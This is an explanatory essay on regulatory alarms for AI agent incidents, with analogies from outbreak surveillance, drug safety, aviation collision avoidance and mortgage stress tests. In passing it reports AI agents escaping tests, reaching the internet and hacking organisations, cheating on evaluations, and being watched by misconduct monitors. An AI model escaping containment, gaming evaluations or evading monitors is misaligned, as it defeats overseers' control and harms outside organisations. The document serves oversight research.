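With α = 1.5, the average incident costs $3 million, but about four in five cost less than that. The worst incident typically costs about $7 million over one year, $31 million over ten years and $144 million over a century. This maximum rises with time even if the industry does not change, so the worst incident in a short history is a poor guide to how bad incidents can get.

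Suppose α falls from 1.5 to 1, perhaps because hospitals have given their agents wider powers. Incidents costing over $1 billion, the amount in California's definition of catastrophic risk, then occur about once in 83 years instead of about once in 2,600. The expected number of reports is still 2.88 and the alarm still sounds in 7% of years, so an alarm that counts reports cannot detect the change. Neither can a severity scale whose top level includes both $50 million and $5 billion incidents. Because so few costly AI incidents are on record, any value of α is a guess, and a modeller should run several.

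Severity also affects which incidents come to light. Suppose ten of the 12 incidents are minor and two are serious, and the regulator learns of 60% of the serious ones but only about 17% of the minor ones. It still expects 2.88 reports. Serious incidents make up a sixth of all incidents but over 40% of the reports, so a severity distribution fitted to the reports would overstate severity. Yet the alarm is worse at detecting a rise in serious incidents. If they double while minor ones stay level, it sounds in only 23% of years. The bias could also run the other way, since a firm has more to lose by admitting a serious incident.

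### When one model fails at many firms

The Poisson process assumes that incidents are independent. Brackwater and its competitors may all have built their agents on the same large language model, so one fault could cause incidents at several of them. The next table varies how incidents are grouped, while keeping the average at 12 incidents a year and each firm's overall chance of reporting an incident at 0.24. In the last column, the number of faults doubles.

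| How the 12 incidents arise | Years with no reports | Years with a false alarm | Doubling caught within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate causes | 6% | 7% | 52% |
| 3 faults, each at 4 firms | 14% | 12% | 49% |
| 1 fault, at 12 firms | 38% | 19% | 46% |

Shared faults make silent years and false alarms more common, and they make real changes slightly harder to catch. The regulator can bring false alarms in the middle row back to 7% by raising the threshold to seven reports, but the alarm then catches a doubling in only 37% of years. A better remedy is to require each report to name the underlying model, so the regulator can count faults as well as incidents.

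Detection can be correlated even when the incidents are not. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* points out that two leading laboratories disclosed the same category of failure within about a week. The incidents had happened over several months, but one company's news led the other to look for similar failures. If a scandal raises the chance of noticing an incident from 0.6 to 0.9 for a year, the false-alarm rate in the example climbs from 7% to about 27%, not counting old incidents that firms discover in the same year. A simulation that leaves out correlated detection will overstate how strongly a burst of reports indicates danger.

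### Calibration data from the news

The example's numbers are invented. A regulator looking for real ones in 2026 would find thousands of recorded incidents but very few measurements of incident rates.

The AI Incident Database is the best-known source. Booth (2026) describes it in *TIME* as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports and reports growth of 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The security firm RockCyber, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. TechRound (2026) gives 346 for 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes. At least part of the difference between the 2025 counts may come from timing, since the database keeps adding incidents to past years (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025).

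How editors work also affects the counts. By Atherton's count, the database added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July 2026. This 37% increase in entries does not necessarily reflect an equal increase in harm. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led editors to search earlier local coverage, and at least 15 of the 148 entries came from Kosovo. Incidents are also entered late. Among entries numbered 1471 to 1592, only about a third have an incident date between May and July, and one concerns an arrest in June 2021. A modeller should therefore sort incidents by the date they happened and treat the latest months as incomplete.

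Most entries are also unlike the incidents that frontier AI laws address. Atherton classified 27 of the 148 as scams and impersonation and 11 as agents and cybersecurity. Several agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff, so the total for the quarter that included the Hugging Face breach undercounts the category a regulator would care about.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically finds events in news articles. In autumn 2026 it listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards, some 11 times as many as the AI Incident Database had numbered by July. Hazards need not have harmed anyone. One article was classed as a hazard, in a label that the OECD marks as AI-generated, on the grounds that it discussed possible future misuse, although no harm had occurred. The monitor also lists a study in which agents developed their own shorthand inside a simulation.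 The monitor's counts have fallen as a share of all AI news, while the AI Incident Database's yearly totals have risen. Neither trend measures safety, because the first depends on how much AI news is published and the second is a raw count. A true rate would divide incidents by a measure of use, such as the number of tasks that agents carried out.

For severity, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies the AI Incident Database's entries by cause and type and assesses how much harm they did. This saves a modeller a lot of reading, but it can't correct for incidents that journalists never covered. In its data, the share of intentionally caused incidents has risen every year since 2021, which could reflect more misuse or more press interest in deepfakes.

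### Calibration data from regulators and laboratories

Reports under AI laws should eventually provide better evidence, but almost none is available yet. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the first annual report under SB 53 is due on 1 January 2027 and will cover only critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The law firm ZwillGen says the attorney general must begin publishing anonymised totals of employees' disclosures on the same date. In the EU, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, but one report is not enough to estimate a rate.

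California's first total of reported incidents could easily be zero. The governor's office refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but no breakout so far has clearly met the state's threshold. The example assumed that lawyers judge half of all noticed incidents reportable. For breakouts under SB 53, the real share may be close to zero, in which case few or no reports would be expected even if many breakouts occur.

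Laboratories' own counts come nearest to a true rate, because some include a denominator. Anthropic found its three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could plausibly have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000 runs. With only three events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. The choice of tests limits the estimate more than the small count does. These were cybersecurity tests in which the models were supposed to attack something, so the rate doesn't carry over to an agent that books hospital appointments. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) also reports that the review looked specifically for access to the internet, so it didn't count other kinds of misbehaviour.

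OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents is a broader source. A model reads the agents' actions and reasoning after each session and passes suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The system has reviewed tens of millions of interactions, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. That is a large denominator, but the number of cases found depends on what the monitor can detect, and a better monitor would find more misbehaviour in the same agents.

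Collections of published cases can't give incident rates because they don't record how much agent activity the cases were drawn from. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, plus two that companies shared anonymously. Anthropic probably has more entries because it published more cases in enough detail to include, so these counts are poor grounds for making its simulated agents seven times as troublesome as OpenAI's. METR also found more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating, but listed only those it thought most interesting. A simulation can draw realistic incidents from such a list, but needs another source for how often they should occur.

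Because of these gaps, a modeller has to use wide ranges. For example, the chance of noticing an incident might lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the chance of judging it reportable between 0.05 and 0.9, and the chance of reporting it between 0.3 and 0.9. Three reports a year would then be consistent with anywhere from four to 2,000 true incidents. Searching a random sample of agents' records at several firms, as Anthropic searched its own test runs, would narrow that range faster than waiting for more reports.

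## Alarm rules tuned on simulated events in medicine and aviation

The alarm for hospital agents was tested on invented incidents in an invented industry. Health agencies and aviation authorities also test alarms on invented events, but they base those events on large collections of real records. Their results suggest how far a regulator can trust such a test and what the regulator needs to have in place first.

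### Planted outbreaks

Public health agencies watch daily counts, such as emergency visits for fever, for signs of an outbreak. To test an alarm based on these counts, researchers add invented patients to real data. Because they know which patients they added, they can measure the share of outbreaks the alarm catches (its sensitivity), how often it sounds when there is no outbreak, and how many days it takes to detect one. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* describes a typical test, in which Reis and Mandl inserted 233 seven-day outbreaks, spaced 15 days apart, into an emergency department's records, then repeated the test with outbreaks of other sizes.

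An alarm can also sound during a simulated outbreak by coincidence. In *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record*, researchers therefore ran each test with and without the simulated patients, and counted an alarm as true only if it sounded in the run with them and not in the run without them. They also started the outbreak in different weeks of the year, because ordinary winter illness can hide an outbreak that would stand out in summer.

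The result depends heavily on the outbreak the tester simulates. Suppose a department sees an average of 20 fever patients a day, varying at random as in the Poisson model of incidents, and the alarm sounds at 32. This rule gives about three false alarms a year. It catches 97% of week-long outbreaks that add ten patients a day, usually within three days, but only 52% of those that add five a day. Published results vary even more. The review *Automated detection of hospital outbreaks* cites one model whose sensitivity ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on its settings and the type of outbreak.

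Simulated outbreaks are better for comparing alarms than for predicting how one will perform. In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) added 310 simulated outbreaks to daily counts of four syndromes from the Seattle area. They compared six algorithms at the same alert rate, 0.01, because otherwise the algorithm that alerted most often would have looked the most sensitive. At that rate, four daily series produce about 15 alerts a year.

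It is much harder to check whether an alarm that finds planted outbreaks also finds real ones. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of the Performances of an Algorithm* describes a cattle-disease alarm that the researchers first considered testing on the French bluetongue epidemics of 2008–2009. They decided against it because they suspected that farmers and vets, who did not yet know the disease, had missed many early cases. *Equine syndromic surveillance in Colorado using veterinary laboratory testing order data* had data on only a few outbreaks of common horse diseases and none of rare ones. Both teams used simulation because they lacked a reliable record of real outbreaks, so they could not check the simulation against reality either. An AI regulator would have to deal with both missed incidents and a shortage of recorded ones.

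One hospital comparison in the review judged alarm rules against a statistical definition of an outbreak. Traditional surveillance caught 62.1% of outbreaks, with a specificity of 97.3% (the share of non-outbreaks that correctly raised no alarm). A simple rule based on the number of cases caught every outbreak, but its specificity was only 47.3%. Researchers then combined the case count with molecular typing, a laboratory method that shows which patients carry the same strain. The combined rule still caught every outbreak, and its specificity was 95.2%, a better result than either method achieved alone. For AI incidents, the nearest equivalent to the strain is the underlying model, which is another reason to require every report to name it.

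Agencies rely on alarms of this kind. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) evaluated three algorithms, two of which Public Health England was using by 2019. Their adoption shows that epidemiologists find them useful, but it can't confirm the sensitivity measured on simulated outbreaks.

### Drugs known to be harmless

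Clinical trials are often too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep searching insurance claims and health records after a drug goes on sale. These searches are prone to error, because people who take a drug differ from people who don't. According to *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource*, randomised trials have shown some estimates from such data to be entirely wrong.

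The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), an American public-private research programme, and its successor OHDSI, an international research network, graded search methods on questions with known answers. Some questions are negative controls, which pair a drug with an outcome it does not cause. For a comparison of depression treatments, *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* gives the example of ingrown nails, which no antidepressant causes. Ingrown nails may still be more common among people taking a drug that doctors prescribe mainly to the elderly, so a good method corrects for age to avoid raising a false signal. To make a positive control, OHDSI researchers start from a negative control and add invented cases among the drug's users until the drug appears to raise the risk by a chosen amount, much as epidemiologists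 plant a simulated outbreak in data.

Negative controls, which pair a drug with an outcome it does not cause, reveal systematic error that ordinary statistical tests do not account for. An estimate of a drug's effect contains random error, with a standard deviation s that shrinks as data accumulate, and systematic error, with a standard deviation b that does not. The usual test signals an effect when the estimate is more than 1.96s from zero. Without systematic error, it would give a false signal for 5% of these pairs. If b equals s, the share is 17%. With four times as much data, s halves but b stays the same, so the share rises to 38%.

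Schuemie and colleagues proposed a remedy called empirical calibration. Researchers run the method on many negative controls, measure how far its answers stray from zero, and widen the threshold accordingly. In the simple model above, the new threshold is

1.96 × √(s² + b²),

which brings false signals back to 5%. The price is that the method misses more weak but real effects, and positive controls show how many. The correction also assumes that the drug under study suffers from the same kinds of bias as the controls.

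Testing the data repeatedly also causes false alarms. If an agency applies a 5% test to the accumulated data every month for a year, a harmless drug has about a one in five chance of triggering a signal at some point, even without systematic error. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration often uses a method that corrects for repeated testing, but that method alone does not correct for systematic error.

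An AI regulator could use negative controls too. Suppose reports about hospital agents rise after an update to the model most of them use. The regulator could check whether reports also rose for agents built on a different model, which the update can't have affected. If they rose just as much, a burst of publicity is a more likely explanation than a fault in the update.

### How ACAS X decides when to warn a pilot

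Aviation engineers went further and used simulation to design the alarm itself. EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, reports in its *ACAS Guide* (2025) that at least 25,000 aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS extends both flight paths in a straight line and allows five seconds for the pilot to react. It then selects the direction, up or down, that gives the greater separation, and the mildest instruction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

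Engineers wrote TCAS as a large collection of if-then rules, which made it hard to change. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report that the latest version took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained few changes, and that more than 80% of TCAS alerts in the American monitoring data came during normal operations.

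The replacement, ACAS X, looks up its decision in a table that a computer has calculated in advance. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, and Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the calculation:

1. Engineers describe each situation with five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous instruction, and the time until the aircraft are horizontally close.
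2. They list the possible actions, such as "climb", "descend" or no alert.
3. They assign probabilities to what happens next. The other aircraft may speed up or slow down its climb at random, and the pilot responds after an uncertain delay.
4. They set costs. A near-collision is very expensive, while an alert, a stronger alert or a reversal of direction costs much less.
5. The computer starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards, finding the cheapest action for every situation at each step.

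In symbols, the expected cost of action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where c is the immediate cost, P the probability that situation s′ comes next, and V(s′) the cost of the best action in s′. Suppose a near-collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 10. In one situation, silence leaves a 3% chance of a near-collision and a "climb" alert leaves 0.5%. Silence then costs 30 and the alert costs 10 + 5 = 15, so the table says "climb", and the computer uses 15 as the value of that situation when it calculates the step before. If the chances are 0.8% and 0.1%, silence costs 8 and the alert 11, so the system stays silent.

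The real problem may involve as many as 10 million situations, but in 2012 a desktop computer could solve it in about ten minutes. The answer surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because it showed that waiting can be best when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. An early instruction may send the pilot the wrong way.

### Tuning on simulated encounters

The table works well only if its penalties are well chosen, and engineers needed realistic encounters to set them. Near-collisions are too rare for radar recordings to supply enough examples, so MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft behave when they are close together. Analysts extracted encounters from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States and fitted two Bayesian networks, which model how variables depend on one another. One network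 generates the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and the other generates the changes from moment to moment. The model reproduces patterns such as aircraft flying faster at higher altitudes.

Holland and colleagues used millions of these encounters to measure safety, and replayed more than 100,000 real encounters to measure unnecessary alerts. Their main safety measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near-collision means two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

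The team went through nine versions in 15 months. The first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. Before any pilot flew with this design, the engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. The ninth version reversed about two-thirds less often than TCAS and had a risk ratio of 1.48%, against 3.60% for TCAS.

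It could also miss a problem if the model left out the relevant situation. An earlier version gave 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the engineers had not explicitly modelled these approaches when they optimised the table. Kochenderfer and colleagues noticed the increase because they had a separate set of test encounters for parallel approaches. Without that set, the overall fall in alerts would have hidden it.

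Random encounters are also an inefficient way to find rare failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore searched for the most likely path to a near-collision using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The search found 18 near-collisions in 100 encounters that began in configurations likely to cause trouble. The team passed its findings to the developers.

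### Did the gains hold up?

Later evaluations tested newer versions of ACAS X on other encounters. The largest was EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), which used a model built from more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data.

| Evaluation | Safety gain over TCAS | Reduction in alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | 47% | 40% |
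| Holland and colleagues, 2013 | 59% | 50% or 59% (the paper gives both) |
| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | 17% to 54%, depending on the encounters | 52% |
| EUROCONTROL, 2022 | 16% to 24% if pilots follow instructions | About 60% |

ACAS X was safer overall in every evaluation, but the safety gain varied by a factor of more than three. The reduction in alerts was more consistent, perhaps partly because alerts are common enough to measure on real encounters, while the safety gain depends on how a model generates near-collisions. In the 2018 figures, the two largest sets of encounters gave gains of 17% and 20%. The gain of 54% came from a much smaller set in which near-collisions were about 100 times as common. The versions of ACAS X also differed, so the table can't separate the effect of the model from that of the design.

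Flight tests checked parts of the system that simulation represented poorly. During development, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, and engineers used the data to correct the simulation as well as the alarm. A nine-month operational evaluation across the United States then showed, according to Katz and colleagues, that the preliminary traffic warnings and the software that tracks other aircraft still needed changes. RTCA, an American standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the version for large airliners was approved for European airspace in March 2025.

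Pilot behaviour remains the least certain part of the model. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of the conflicting one from TCAS. TCAS should have reversed its instruction to the other crew, but its logic did not cover this case. EUROCONTROL counts eight similar occurrences, none of them collisions, in European airspace over the next five years. The next version of TCAS corrected the fault. Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, warn that standard simulations still model pilots the same way in every encounter, and so may underestimate the risk where pilots are unlikely to respond. EUROCONTROL did simulate encounters in which one pilot ignored the instruction, and in those the safety gain of ACAS X rose to about 47%.

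ACAS X has not been in service long enough to confirm these figures, and EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring it in operation. TCAS has been in service much longer. Between 1970 and 2025 the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners fell by a factor of nearly 100, but better radar, training and air traffic control contributed as well as TCAS. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, from the US accident investigator NTSB, explains that the airliner's TCAS worked as designed but did not tell the crew to climb or descend, because its stronger alerts are turned off at low altitude. Designers accept such limits partly to avoid nuisance alerts, so a system can meet its specification and still give no alert before an accident.

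### Which conditions AI incidents meet

These projects did best when they had plenty of real background data, a slowly changing process, a measurable outcome, and a check in the field. AI incidents only partly meet these conditions.

Radar records an aircraft whether or not its pilot reports anything, but a regulator learns about most AI incidents from firms or the press. The closest equivalents to radar tracks are logs of what AI agents did, like those Anthropic searched, and most of these logs are held inside companies. A regulator with access to such logs from several developers could build something like an encounter model.

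AI most clearly fails the stability condition. Aircraft obey the same physics every year, but EUROCONTROL still had to remove the effects of past TCAS instructions from its radar data because pilots' responses had changed the flight paths. It also cautioned that its model did not cover future operations. AI developers release new models within months, and firms may change their behavior in response to the rule. An alarm tuned on last year's agents could therefore be out of date before the regulator finishes testing it.

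Investigators can usually establish some AI outcomes, such as whether an agent entered another company's server, but "loss of control" and "materially increased risk" are much more open to dispute than a distance of 500 feet between aircraft. Aviation analysts also count near misses. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten near-collisions is an actual collision, so counting near-collisions gives analysts at least ten times as many events to study. Most of this advantage is lost under California's reporting threshold.

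Regulators could already run a field check modeled on planted outbreaks. With a developer's agreement, a regulator could insert records of harmless invented incidents into the developer's logs and count how many the developer reports. If it reported 12 of 50, the estimated chance of detection would be 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 37%. An average of three real reports a year would then imply between 8 and 21 incidents a year, instead of the 4 to 2,000 estimated by guesswork. The estimate would hold only if the planted cases resembled real ones and the staff could not tell them apart. The regulator would also have to plant them in the raw logs, because a case placed in the compliance team's inbox would skip the step where somebody must notice it.

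## How severe a scenario, how current a model: the stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Unlike an alarm, which reacts to harm that has already begun, a supervisory stress test examines harm that may never happen. From 2002 to 2008, the United States used such a test to set legal requirements for two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both passed every test and then failed. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt a central part of the test to find out why.

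Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that Congress chartered to keep money flowing to home buyers. They buy mortgages from lenders, or guarantee that investors in bundles of mortgages will be paid even if borrowers default. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. In 1992 Congress, worried about the potential cost to taxpayers, created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them. The same law set two requirements for their capital, which is the amount a firm can lose before it becomes insolvent. One was a flat minimum of 2.5% of the assets on a company's books plus 0.45% of the mortgages it guaranteed for others, and the other depended on a stress test.

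### How the test worked

OFHEO needed almost a decade to write the test and began enforcing it in the third quarter of 2002. It started from a statistical model of borrowers. In each quarter a borrower can keep paying, repay the loan early or default. The model gives every loan a default score D and an early-repayment score P. Both depend on features such as the loan's age, its original size relative to the value of the house, and the probability that the house is now worth less than the debt. The chance of default in that quarter is

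e^D / (1 + e^D + e^P).

With D = −6 and P = −3, the chance is 0.24%. If falling house prices raise D to −5, the chance increases to 0.64%. OFHEO used mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how much each feature adds to the scores.

The law also required a benchmark, the worst losses on loans from at least two consecutive years in neighbouring states that together had at least 5% of the US population. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, of which 14.9% defaulted within ten years. It then adjusted the model so that its forecasts for those loans matched what had happened.

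OFHEO then ran a ten-year scenario in which house prices across the whole country followed the path they had taken in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. They rose by 2% over the first ten quarters and then fell by 11% from their peak. Interest rates moved up or down by as much as six percentage points in the first year and stayed there. OFHEO ran the scenario with rates moving in each direction and used the one that hurt the company more.

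Finally, a program added up the fees that each company would earn and the losses it would suffer over the ten years. Frame and colleagues illustrate the calculation with four loans totalling $510,000, followed for three quarters. Two default, with losses of $17,680 and $61,985. Net of fees and in present value, the losses total $75,034, or 14.7% of the loans. In the real test, a company needed enough capital to stay solvent throughout the ten years, plus 30% to cover bad management and operational failures.

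### "Effectively zero"

OFHEO (2002) announced in June that both companies had passed a first run of the test. Fannie Mae had $26.3 billion of capital and needed $20.2 billion to pass, while Freddie Mac had $21.4 billion and needed $5.7 billion. The flat minimum was higher than the stress-test requirement for both companies, so the test did not require either to hold more capital. OFHEO called the test "state-of-the-art" and promised that the rule would evolve. It also acknowledged that the model treated every mortgage as prime, meaning a loan to a borrower with good credit.

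Three months earlier, Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag (2002), in *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard*, had concluded that the government's risk from a default by the companies was "effectively zero". They simulated three million possible futures and put the odds of one as severe as the test's scenario below one in 500,000. Fannie Mae commissioned and published the paper. Joseph Stiglitz had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before.

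The argument was that a company able to survive the scenario could fail only in a worse one, so its chance of failing had to be smaller than the chance of the scenario. This holds only if the test calculates losses correctly. If the model understates defaults, a milder downturn can bankrupt the company. Stiglitz and his co-authors discussed the danger of a faulty model but thought that the 30% margin and OFHEO's examiners gave additional protection.

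The probability was also tiny partly because of how matches were counted. In one set of three million futures, 49,777 had a first-year fall in interest rates as large as the test's. In 29,709 of those, rates also stayed low for nine more years. None of these also had a gap between short-term and long-term rates that resembled the test's. Adding details to a scenario makes it less likely without making a company safer. Stiglitz and colleagues also found no matches when they combined only the first-year rate change with the test's credit losses. But their credit-loss data consisted of fewer than 20 annual figures, starting in 1983, which is very little evidence about a national housing crash.

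Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. On 6 September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control of them, and the Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion. The companies had passed the test on the basis of their own accounts. After OFHEO made Fannie Mae correct its books, the revised figures showed its capital below the flat minimum in 2002 and 2003, and almost exactly equal to the stress-test requirement in 2003.

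### A default model estimated once

To separate the model's errors from the scenario's, Frame and colleagues ran OFHEO's default model on actual house prices and interest rates. Defaults during the crisis were still four to five times the forecast. The actual two-year default rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and rose to 2.5% in 2008, while the model's forecast stayed near 0.5%.

OFHEO had never re-estimated the model, although the relationships in it were changing. In data from before 2000, borrowers who had financed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had financed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008 they were 16 times as likely.

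Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the model every quarter on the latest seven years of data, which cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. In a third version, they added credit scores, whether borrowers lacked proof of income, local unemployment and county-level house prices. This version predicted the surge in defaults but overestimated its size. Most of the improvement came from unemployment and county prices. They chose these variables after the crash, so the third version probably overstates what a regulator could have achieved at the time, whereas the second version needed only newer data.

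They also reran the stress test with each model. The table shows when the estimated loss on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business, would have exceeded the flat 0.45% minimum for guaranteed loans.

| Default model | Above 0.45% with OFHEO's scenario | Above 0.45% with the true price path | Estimated loss at the takeover, OFHEO's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 0.51% |
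| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | By the end of 2006 | 3.7% |

OFHEO's combination of scenario and model would have shown a shortfall in the quarter when the companies collapsed. Either updating the model or using the true path of house prices would, alone, have shown it three quarters earlier. Both changes together, with the extra variables, would have shown it almost two years before the takeover.

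An earlier warning might not have saved the companies. OFHEO would have had to make them raise a lot of capital quickly, charge higher fees or shrink their business. Frame and colleagues point out that any of these could have made mortgages harder to get and deepened the crisis.

### How bad should the scenario be?

House prices fell by 18%, compared with 11% in the scenario. Frame and colleagues think the mild scenario explains how the companies could fail despite passing the test, but they do not think it condemns the test by itself. A scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure might cost more, in capital that companies must hold, than the added stability is worth. The national fall was also the largest since house-price indices began, and the credit rating agencies failed to foresee it too.

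The defence is convincing for the size of the fall in house prices, since any scenario short of the worst imaginable leaves some chance of a worse outcome, and a regulator can reasonably accept that. It is much less convincing for the timing, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, and in OFHEO's scenario prices rose during most of that period. Frame and colleagues do criticise this choice.

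Another weakness was that the test assumed the same 11% fall in house prices however far they had already risen. According to OFHEO's 2002 announcement, prices had gained 24% in three years, which made existing loans look safer and so reduced the capital the test required. A boom therefore lowered the requirement, whereas a regulator worried about bubbles would want it to rise.

A regulator can also work backwards to find how far house prices would have to fall before each company ran out of capital. Legislators could then judge whether such a fall was believable, instead of relying on one chosen scenario. In 2002 OFHEO said it meant to pursue more "what if" scenarios. But the old default model would have made this result too reassuring as well, because it underestimated defaults even when given the actual house prices.

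### Leaving out new business

The test covered only loans that the companies already held, guaranteed or had contracted to take on. But they kept buying and guaranteeing mortgages, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. Because the test ignored future loans, even the improved versions showed the companies as healthy until the housing market turned. Taken literally, the results imply that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible.

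Congress had deliberately left new business out at first. In a 1991 test by the US housing department, both companies survived a ten-year depression if they took on no new loans, but failed if they were assumed to keep accepting loans on pre-depression terms. Congress allowed OFHEO to reconsider the exclusion after four years and asked two of its own agencies for advice.

In *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test* (2002), Congress's audit agency, GAO, recommended against adding new business to the test because any assumption about it would be "inherently speculative". OFHEO could estimate borrowers' behaviour from past data, but it had no comparable way to predict what managers would do in a crisis, and its guess could decide whether a company passed. In *The New-Business Assumption in the Risk-Based Capital Rule* (2003), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected managers to raise fees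 and tighten standards after a short delay. New loans would then probably be profitable, and the profits could hide a shortage of capital for the old ones.

Both agencies were right that the result would depend heavily on what the test assumed about new loans. But leaving them out is also an assumption, and the 1991 test had already shown how much difference it made. OFHEO could have published results with and without new loans. A test that included them was feasible. GAO mentions that another regulator included replacement loans in its ten-year test of Farmer Mac, a smaller company that deals in farm mortgages. CBO underestimated the damage that managers could do before they recognised a crisis, although it conceded that they would probably take on some unprofitable loans at the start.

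### Why OFHEO did not update the model

The 1992 law required OFHEO to consult the public on the test, to publish it, and to specify it so precisely that anyone with the data could apply it. OFHEO therefore put every equation and parameter into the regulation, which fills 146 pages of the government's official journal. According to OFHEO's *Risk Based Capital Simulation Application Download*, the agency also offered the public its computer code and a sample data set. Its acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box". The drawback of this openness was that OFHEO had to amend a federal regulation to make any material change to the model.

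Politics made amendments even harder. The two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, its initial budget for 2005 required it to replace its director before receiving the money.

Frame and colleagues present this explanation as their belief, and it cannot be complete, because OFHEO did amend other parts of the rule. As OFHEO (2008) explained, some of the rule's formulas had recorded profits on foreclosed mortgages where there should have been losses. A basic check of a few loans by hand could have exposed the error. OFHEO's *Risk-based capital*, the proposal behind a set of technical amendments adopted in December 2006, already mentioned plans to adjust these formulas, but the correction took effect only on 25 June 2008, ten weeks before the takeover. The final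 rule in the Federal Register (2008) estimates that the correction would have raised Fannie Mae's requirement for the third quarter of 2006 from $22.5 billion to $32.0 billion, though the company would still have passed.

Full publication may have had another drawback. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, an earlier draft by Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013), argues that publication let the companies take risks that the model captured badly, such as lending to people with weak credit histories. Both companies had copies of the test and used it in their planning, but the evidence that they exploited it on a large scale is weaker. Among their new 30-year fixed-rate loans, the 10th-percentile credit score fell only from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007.

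### If an AI law contained its own risk model

The same problems could arise in an AI law. Suppose that a law passed in 2027 requires Brackwater, the invented maker of hospital agents, to carry enough insurance for a bad year. The law itself contains the formula:

insurance = tasks per year × incidents per task × 3 × cost per incident.

The 3 represents a stress scenario in which incidents triple for a year. Legislators base the incident rate on the agents of 2026, which ask a clerk before canceling an appointment and cause one serious incident per 10 million tasks. Brackwater's agents carry out 100 million tasks a year at 200 hospitals, and an incident costs $200,000 on average, so the company needs $6 million of insurance.

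By 2029 the agents cancel appointments without asking, and the true incident rate is four times as high. Brackwater has signed up 300 more hospitals since its last annual test. An ordinary year now brings 100 incidents, which cost $20 million in total, and a bad year would cost $60 million. Brackwater still passes the test with $6 million of insurance. A harsher scenario would hardly help, since doubling the stress factor would raise the required insurance to only $12 million.

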